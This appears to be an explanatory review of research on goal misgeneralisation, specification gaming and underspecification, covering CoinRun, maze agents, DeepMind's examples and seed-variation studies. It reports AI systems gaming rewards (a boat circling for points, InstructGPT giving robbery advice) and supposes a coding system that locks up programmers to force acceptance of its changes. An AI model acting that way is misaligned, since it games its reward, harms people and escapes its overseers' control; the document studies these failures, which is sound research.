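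The DeepMind group's definition requires that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training or a different prompt would get it to do so. It is sometimes hard to judge whether a system meets this condition. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, mentions an image classifier that learned to call a tumour malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. One could describe it as competently pursuing the goal of finding rulers or as bad at finding cancer. Hadshar adds that developers are unlikely to release a system whose wrong goal makes it fail this visibly.

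In goal misgeneralisation the reward is correct, which distinguishes it from *specification gaming*. DeepMind defines specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. OpenAI saw this in an agent it trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race, because it could score more by going round in a circle hitting targets, even though it kept crashing and catching fire.

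The boat scored highly on its designers' reward function, and they could have prevented the problem by writing a better one. The CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward function it was trained on once the coin was moved. That function needed no correction, since it gave the right reward on every training level and would have done so on the new levels too.

### What the labellers would have said

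A program calculates the reward in CoinRun, so anyone can find out what the reward would be in a new level. This is much harder when the rewards come from people. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model from 2022, on human ratings to make it helpful, truthful and harmless, but it would still give advice on how to rob a grocery store. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, but OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training. They might have rated this advice highly, which would make it specification gaming.

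One test is whether the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal to the harmful answer. If so, the harmful answer is an example of goal misgeneralisation, and otherwise it is specification gaming. The DeepMind group asked the researchers behind InstructGPT, who guessed that some labellers would have given the harmful answers high scores and others low ones. *Goal Misgeneralization* therefore lists InstructGPT only as a possible case.

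The test can fail even if the labellers never disagree. Suppose a system writes changes to a company's software and earns a reward whenever a programmer accepts one. In training, the programmers accept only useful changes. After its release, the system locks up some programmers and forces them to accept useless changes. If the reward was for changes that programmers accept, the system is earning a lot of reward, and this is specification gaming. If the reward was for useful changes, it is earning none, and this is goal misgeneralisation. Every accepted change in training was useful, so the training record fits both descriptions of the reward and underdetermines the developers' own rule in the same way as the system's.

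Another objection to the test is that a rating nobody gave cannot have influenced the system, so it seems an odd basis for classifying the failure. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, a forum post, suggests classifying failures by their main cause, which could be incorrect rewards during training or the learner's inductive biases. This avoids the hypothetical question, but many failures have both causes. If labellers gave 1 per cent of bad answers a high score and the system then behaved badly in a new situation, it may be impossible to say which cause was the main one. The experiments with games avoid these difficulties because the researchers wrote the reward functions and could check the reward in every level.

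### Agents and devices

"Competent" and "goal" also need definitions. Langosco and colleagues borrow a method that Laurent Orseau and others proposed in 2018, which compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. An *agent* is a system that acts to achieve some goal. A *device* simply follows a fixed policy, as a thermostat does. Write τ for a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one run. The probability of that trajectory under each explanation is

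p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or device, and each goal is a reward function. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

For example, suppose a robot in a maze with 100 squares takes 18 steps, all of them on the direct route to one corner. An agent is equally likely to have any square as its goal, and it takes the correct step 90 per cent of the time. The corner alone contributes 0.9¹⁸ × 1/100, or about 0.0015, to the first sum. If the only device considered moves in one of four directions at random, the second sum is 0.25¹⁸, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so the agent explanation is far better. Now suppose the robot wanders, so that at most nine of its 18 steps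 lead towards any one square. If an agent's wrong steps are spread evenly over the other three directions, the first sum is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the device explanation is better by a factor of at least 700.

Langosco and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation on a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a larger −log p means the trajectory is less probable under that explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
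|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random when it starts from a new position | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly classified the second behaviour as an agent with the wrong goal and the third as a capability failure, but the researchers had scripted these trajectories to be clear examples of each type. They concede that for larger environments it is hard to choose a prior over goals and the calculation quickly becomes impractical. For the video games, they instead watched what the trained agents did and proposed a plausible goal.

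Langosco and colleagues also give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the system to learn skills that still work in a new environment, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions. Second, a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but stop correlating with it in the new environment. Both conditions hold for most real tasks, but they are not sufficient, because the system might still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect the system to learn the proxy when it uses simpler features or offers more frequent progress than the intended goal. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

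### The coin

All four main experiments use Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. The agents see the screen as pixels. Unless an experiment required otherwise, the researchers trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The results were consistent across several random seeds.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the run. For the test, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

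An agent that could not see coins would still touch some of them by accident, so the researchers calculated how often this would happen. The real agent went to the end without touching the coin slightly less often than such an agent would, which suggests that the coin had a small influence on it.

They then trained further agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failures. A reader of jbkjr and Langosco's earlier version, which had a similar graph, estimated that failures fell to about a third. The reader also noticed that agents trained with more random coins died or got stuck more often, so they may have lost some skill as their goals improved.

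If 2 per cent of the levels have randomly placed coins, the rule "always run to the end" no longer fits all the training data. An agent following it would still earn the full reward in the other 98 per cent and so lose very little, but the agents mostly learned to go for the coin. A few informative cases can therefore change how a system extrapolates, although the number needed will vary with the task.

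### The cheese, the gem and the keys

In the first maze experiment, the agent was a mouse that earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to that corner.

Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, with region sizes from 1 to 16. With larger regions, the mice became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they continued to use the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because "go to the corner" was no longer a perfect proxy. The training record ruled out that simple rule, which would sometimes have taken the mouse past the cheese, but it was still compatible with a mixed rule, such as "go to the corner, and then to any cheese nearby".

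The second maze experiment gave the agent a choice between colour and shape. In training, the agent earned a reward for reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. In the test, it could go to a red line or a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the 2021 version, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Both agents favoured colour over shape. Researchers have since trained many more agents to find out why.

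Choosing the gem is misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The reward function for yellow lines does not show which goal they wanted, because it was never used to score a red line or a yellow gem.

The fourth experiment used a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up keys by walking over them, uses up one key to open each chest, and earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though half of them were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in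 the top right corner of the screen.

Here the proxy and the intended goal differed throughout training, because keys alone earned no reward. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They suggest that it learned this partly because keys gave it more frequent signs of progress. The runs in which the agent chased the inventory are harder to classify, because it was pursuing keys but not competently, as it was trying to walk into a picture of them.

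### The actor and the critic

The agents in these experiments have two parts. The *actor* is the policy, which chooses the actions. The *critic* estimates how much future reward the agent will get from the current state. During training, the learning algorithm uses the critic's estimates to determine which of the actor's actions to make more likely. The actor doesn't use those estimates when it chooses an action, so the states it steers towards can differ from the states the critic rates highly.

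Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's estimates on 950 images from CoinRun, taken at different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference. When they looked at which pixels affected the estimate most, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

The evidence so far left open whether the actor was also heading for the wall. To test this, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. The actor therefore moved past the point where the critic's value estimate was highest, which was just before the wall.

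The researchers conclude that the critic learned a proxy for the coin and the actor learned a proxy for the critic's proxy. If this is right, improving the critic might not be enough to fix an agent's goal. One limitation of the test is that training runs ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent had never received a reward or a penalty for what it did after arriving. Training therefore did not cover passing through the wall either, and the actor's bias also determined what the agent did there.

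### Examples without a video game reward

DeepMind's examples, summarised by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, show that the problem does not require a particular kind of training. In one, an agent had to visit several coloured spheres in the right order but was not given the order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that visited them in that order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and received repeated penalties, even though it could observe them.

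Another agent operated in a small grid with apples, shields and monsters. Apples gave a reward, and shields protected the agent from the monsters. Monsters were always present in the short training runs, so collecting shields was important. In longer runs, there were eventually no monsters left and the agent should have turned to the apples, but it continued to collect shields.

A third agent earned its reward by chopping down trees, and it never stopped learning. While it was slow, chopping faster always brought more reward. It then became fast enough to cut down every tree, although it would have earned more in the long run by leaving some to regrow. The trees eventually grew back, and the agent learned to chop sustainably. Continued learning therefore does not remove the problem. Whenever a learning system acts, its training history is its experience so far, which may not cover the present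 situation. If the trees had been unable to grow back, the agent would have learned to leave some standing only after they were all gone.

In the language-model example, the researchers gave Gopher, a large DeepMind model, a prompt with worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions like x + y − 3. Every example had two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before giving the answer. The researchers did not change Gopher's weights, so the examples in the prompt served as its training record. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it still produced an unnecessary question, such as what 6 was. The examples fitted both "find out what you need to know, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer".

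Some readers saw these as capability failures. They pointed out that the tree-chopping agent recovered, and that it is awkward to say a language model has goals. The second objection carries some weight for the Gopher example, because a single unnecessary question is weak evidence of a goal. It carries less for the agent that followed its partner, because that agent carried out a long and skilful sequence of actions with one recognisable purpose.

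These examples show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but not how often to expect it, because some took much more effort to produce than others. The DeepMind researchers came across the agent that followed its partner, and InstructGPT's harmful answers, without trying to produce them. The monster game needed a lot of adjustment. At first the agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Other attempts failed. In one, the researchers tested whether a language model that had summarised news articles would learn to value stating facts, and would then make some up when it summarised essays that contained none. It sometimes made facts up, but its behaviour was too erratic to count as competent pursuit of a goal.

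### Which goal did the agent learn?

The claim that an agent has learned to "move right" is itself an extrapolation from finite evidence. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain what their agents did. In an interview that Hadshar quotes, Victoria Krakovna, one of the DeepMind researchers, said that "goal misgeneralisation" is partly a shorthand, and that "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal". The agent might just be following a bad rule of thumb. Hadshar concluded in 2023 that the evidence for goal misgeneralisation was "sparse" and "open to interpretation", and that all the examples came from demonstrations rather than systems in real use.

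In the extreme case, any behaviour is optimal for some goal, such as the goal of doing exactly what the system did. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes to avoid this problem by measuring how well we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it is maximising some function of the resulting states, not of the actions themselves. This permits goals such as "be at the cheese" but excludes "turn left, then right, then left".

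Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply that this leaves the choice of goal open. If a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, does it want that piece or any cheese? Would it still run if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow? In general, they ask how an observer could distinguish a goal with n conditions from a goal with the same n conditions and one more. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a good score shows only that a particular model fits the system well. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces the agents-and-devices method to a similar view, Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which holds roughly that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system has goals.

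Langosco and colleagues' definition uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal after observing a trajectory. The update can distinguish "move right" from "move to the wall" only in levels where the two goals lead to different actions, such as those with a permeable wall. Many of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions about the mouse also concern what it would do in a new situation. For example, we could test whether it would run for tomorrow's cheese by offering it some.

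Kripke's question, about descriptions that agree in every possible situation, is the only one that no test can settle. In practice, though, each test a developer runs rules out only the rival descriptions it was designed to exclude. The wall experiment, for example, does not distinguish "move right" from "move away from the starting point". Reversing the levels could distinguish them, but the agent would then also have to cope with a mirror image of everything it had learned.

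A reader of the 2021 post suggested a different goal for the agent with the keys, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests". An agent with this goal would go on to open the remaining chests unless its inventory distracted it, whereas an agent whose only goal was to collect keys would have no reason to. The reader asked whether the agent opened them, but the published description, which mentions the agent "sometimes visiting chests", does not clearly show which goal it had.

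Another possible explanation of the CoinRun result is that the agent does pursue coins but fails to recognise one in an unusual place. jbkjr and Langosco found some evidence for this when they examined a CoinRun network that other researchers had studied. With the coin in its usual place, one internal feature seemed to detect it. With coins in random places, several features responded to coins together with other things, such as buzzsaws, and none seemed to detect coins reliably in every context. They called the results somewhat inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the earlier study, pointed out that the network came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only difference. If the agent can't recognise a misplaced coin, its failure is partly a failure of capability, and the line between capability failures and goal misgeneralisation is less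 sharp than the definition suggests.

The same question arises for language models that act as agents. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the usual methods for inferring goals from behaviour rely on assumptions about how well an agent acts, and these assumptions are unlikely to hold for such models. The paper therefore evaluates an agent's actions against what the agent appears to believe about its surroundings, because an agent with the right goal can still go to the wrong place if those beliefs are mistaken.

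### Inside the maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) were already examining the inner workings of these systems as well as their behaviour when Hadshar wrote that researchers could observe only the behaviour. Their paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studies a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco's group had trained to steer a mouse to cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares in the upper right corner.

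The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. A prediction that it would always reach the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, so this mouse usually went to the cheese. A simple statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: from the corner to the cheese, and from the choice point to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance helped predict the mouse's choice even when the number of steps was the same, as if the mouse responded to cheese that looked close.

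Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which. One could also say that it has a single goal that weighs the cheese against the corner according to distance. The mouse's behaviour in these mazes fits both descriptions, and a developer could use the same three distances to predict its next move under either.

The researchers then examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values moved with the cheese. To test whether these 11 channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their values with values from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the choice point in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was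 in the same place. In many mazes they could also redirect the mouse by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels, after which it headed for the corresponding part of the maze.

So even when this mouse walks past the cheese to the corner, its network has parts that track cheese and can steer the mouse towards it. "It only wants to reach the corner" is therefore a poor description of the network, although it fits some of the behaviour perfectly. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than editing the channels did, which suggests that other parts of the network also respond to cheese.

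### The coin in the International AI Safety Report

These small experiments have become the standard illustration of goal misgeneralisation. In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues use the CoinRun result in a box on how AI systems can become misaligned. They distinguish goal misspecification, where the goal a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect proxy for what they want, from goal misgeneralisation, where the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. CoinRun is their only example of goal misgeneralisation. They also mention more varied training environments as one promising remedy, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has since tested methods that choose training levels by how far the agent falls short of the best possible score.

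In the experiment with the permeable wall, the agent went past the coin's old location every time. This counts against Bengio and colleagues' description, in which the agent ignored the coin and went to the coin's "original location instead". Their description does fit the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels, where moving right also takes it to the old location.

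## Same training task, different seeds and orders

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin with every random seed the researchers used. Other researchers have repeated a training run dozens or hundreds of times with the same task and reward. The resulting systems scored alike on familiar cases but acted differently on unfamiliar ones.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution. The term describes what a particular procedure might produce if someone ran it again, unlike underdetermination, which is about which rules fit the evidence.

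One example from D'Amour and colleagues has only two adjustable numbers. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. That rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But at the peak, about 30 per cent of the population is infected with the first pair of values and less than 5 per cent with the second. When the researchers fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

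They distinguish underspecification from cases where the data favour the wrong rule. One classifier of skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink helped predict the training labels, so any well-trained model should have learned to use it, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. When the procedure is underspecified, however, models trained the same way can have different faults.

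Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones, so a developer could not have found the most robust classifier by picking the one with the best ordinary score. The researchers also trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical patterns of confidence on images from the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different patterns on images from a fifth.

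*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes 100 copies of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence implies the other, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

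### A thousand maze agents

These systems only assigned labels or scores. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) asked in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* whether the seed could also change what an agent pursues. They began with the maze agent that had learned to reach a yellow line and then mostly chose a yellow gem over a red line. The game shrinks each picture before the agent sees it. In a sample of levels, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so the agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it could not see the line.

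They therefore built a simpler version, with small mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. This cut the computing time for a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and they trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million runs.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each one on the same 1,000 new levels. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for a random agent. An agent heading for one object will cross the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80 per cent of levels as a full preference. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several equally competent agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem, while others still preferred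 the gem.

The explanation is probably that the agent receives the picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green grid, and both work well in training. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't see a red line, but a green line looks exactly like the yellow one it learned to reach. An agent that uses only the red grid can see the yellow gem but not the green line.

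To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line generally also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as they should if the choice of grid explains the behaviour. The first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second.

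That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learned something about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears only in the red grid. They expected no misgeneralisation, but the agents split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

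The seed determined both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the agents' training records were similar but not identical. Some of the differences between agents may therefore come from the mazes they trained in. But the agents trained on yellow lines never saw a gem or a line of another colour during training, so their training never rewarded one of these preferences over another. Agents with different starting weights also soon make different moves, which makes it hard to keep records identical in reinforcement learning.

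In the largest experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. The researchers then tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random movement when each of the two lines appeared in only one grid. Chance can hardly explain a strong preference across 1,000 levels, although the researchers were searching for oddities among more than 11,000 measurements and so were likely to find some. They dismissed one apparent inconsistency as a statistical artefact.

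If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, training 100 agents gives only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that nobody could feasibly train a frontier model that many times. They warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold if its developers retrained it with another seed.

### Starting weights and the order of examples

A seed usually sets several things at once. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) varied two of them separately across 270 small transformers trained to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could learn to accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only strings that are also properly nested. The string "(())" satisfies both rules, while "))((" satisfies only the first. Every training string satisfied both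 rules or neither, so a network could follow either rule and make no mistakes in training.

The networks all made five passes through the same 200,000 training strings and reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not correctly nested. Some networks accepted all of these strings, while others rejected nearly all of them. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the examples changed the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points. Overall, the two changes had effects of about the same size.

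Some of the networks followed a third rule. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay (a setting that pushes weights towards zero), 18 judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for about half of those a network should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. So a developer who knows which rule a network follows on its training cases can't assume it follows the same rule elsewhere.

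The outcome was partly predictable, however. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while two-layer networks usually favoured it. A statistical model using only the number of layers, the width and the weight decay could distinguish a nesting network from a non-nesting one in 95 per cent of new pairs. This fell to 54 per cent, barely better than guessing, for combinations of depth and weight decay absent from the data used to fit the model.

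For those new combinations, a better predictor was whether any component inside the network consistently tracked the points in a familiar string where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. In 73 per cent of pairs, this identified the network that followed the nesting rule. Oddly, disabling such components made some networks follow the nesting rule more often, so their presence can predict the rule without causing it.

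### Goals learned one after another

Developers usually train large models in several stages, each with its own data or reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) stud
ies how an earlier goal affects what an agent pursues after training on a later one. The agents moved through small mazes towards a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring.

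The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. For the tests, they added one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects, and placed each of the 276 possible pairs together in mazes. Each agent did 100 runs with each pair.

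Agents trained without distractors only ever had one object to reach, so training did not require them to choose consistently between two. To measure consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the difference between two scores setting the probability that the agent would choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure also covers another 190 agents that trained with distractor objects in their mazes.

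On average, shape had more influence than colour on what the agents pursued after training. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But there were exceptions. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things, although one trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses.

Agents also kept their early goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This resembles gradient starvation, since pursuing red objects already earned the reward.

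Reversing the order of two goals with a shared feature could change the agent's preferences considerably. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million weights with a model that has ten adjustable numbers, called latent variables, and simulates the same training on it.

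Each object becomes a list φ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The model gives the object a value

v = φ · Sw

where w contains the ten latent variables. S is a table of numbers that determines how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. If a maze contains objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is

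e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1)

The 1 represents the possibility that the agent runs out of time before reaching either.

The method simulates a training stage by taking 100 small steps of gradient ascent on p + τh(p), where p is the predicted probability of reaching the goal and h(p) is its entropy. The entropy is highest when p is 1/2, so it stops p from approaching 1. If there is no distractor, the goal's value moves towards 1/τ. The second stage starts with the latent variables' values from the end of the first. S, τ and the starting value of w contain 57 numbers, which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young fitted these numbers to reduce the error between the predictions and real agents' choices.

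A simplified case shows how this produces order effects. Suppose all features start with a value of 0, crosses gain value twice as fast as red or diamonds, and training continues until the goal's total value is 6. Training one agent on a red cross adds 2 to red and 4 to crosses. Training a second agent on a red diamond adds 3 to red and 3 to diamonds. If the second agent then trains on a red cross, red already supplies 3 of the required 6, so training adds only 1 to red and 2 to crosses.

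| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 4 | 2 | 4 |

When the maze contains a blue diamond and a blue cross, the agent that trained on the diamond first chooses the diamond in 73 per cent of the runs that reach either one, and the agent that trained on the cross first chooses the cross in 88 per cent. Both agents trained on the same two goals and give each a value of at least 6. As in the earlier game with an exit and a coin, the result depends on the starting weights, which here are the weights left by the first stage of training. The relative speeds in this example are close to those Brown and Young obtained for real agents, which were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds.

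They compared the full method with simpler versions, using a measure of error that is zero for perfect predictions. The table's middle column gives the error for agents left out of the fitting. For the last column, they fitted each version only to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two.

| Version | Error on held-out agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
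|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Treats every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full method did best, and it could predict the effects of two-stage training without using any two-stage agents to set its 57 numbers. The version that used only the last stage did much worse, so an agent's earlier goal clearly matters. Taking order into account improved predictions very little for held-out agents. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation, and that their method may not fully capture them.

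Any method that adds up separate values for colour and shape has limited accuracy. Even when the values were fitted directly to each agent's own choices, the error was 0.125, while the full method, fitted to all the agents, had an error of 0.151. The full method predicted the preferred object correctly in 79 to 88 per cent of clear cases, depending on how the researchers treated runs that reached neither object. These percentages come from the same data the researchers used to fit the method.

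The setting made prediction easier, because the researchers knew in advance which features an object could have and used one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages. The method also learns from other agents' choices in the test mazes, so it can predict how a new training history will affect behaviour there. Brown and Young did not show that it can predict behaviour in a kind of situation where nobody has observed any agent.

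They also trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the large number of related training histories partly makes up for this. That argument is reasonable for the averages but less convincing for comparisons between two or three individual agents, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed can change an agent's preference.

### Colour in one maze and shape in another

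Brown and Young found that shape outweighs colour, which seems to conflict with the earlier maze results, in which agents mostly followed colour. They connect their finding with a known tendency of convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, to classify by shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used a convolutional network, so this tendency can't fully explain the difference.

The two experiments compared different colours and shapes, in pictures with different levels of detail. Yellow appears in two of the three colour grids, while red and blue each appear in only one, so the agents had two ways to find a yellow line. In the original maze game, an object could shrink to between one and four pixels, leaving almost no shape to recognise, while each object in Brown and Young's mazes occupied 16 by 16 pixels. Brown and Young's result is an average, and in their data red had more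 influence than the diamond shape. Neither experiment establishes a general preference for colour or shape, and a developer would need to know which features most influence a particular network in a particular environment.

### Seeds and order in language models

Training a language model repeatedly is expensive, so most seed studies use small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights. Two of the nine largest had sudden jumps in error during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that these two models' predictions were far from those of the other seven.

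Larger models may be less affected by the seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked how similar the next-token predictions of models with different seeds were during training. The predictions became more alike, then sharply less alike. Later in training they slowly converged again in larger models, and faster the larger the model, but never did in the smaller ones. But this measures average agreement, which may hide differences on unusual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers had such differences despite nearly equal average scores on ordinary images.

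Other studies varied the seed only in fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times each with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning still substantially increased harmfulness in every run, so the increase was predictable, though its size was not.

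The pretrained model often matters more than the seed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data, and the seed added a little variation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the training steps. At the same training error, no schedule they tried made the model meaningfully less harmful on other questions.

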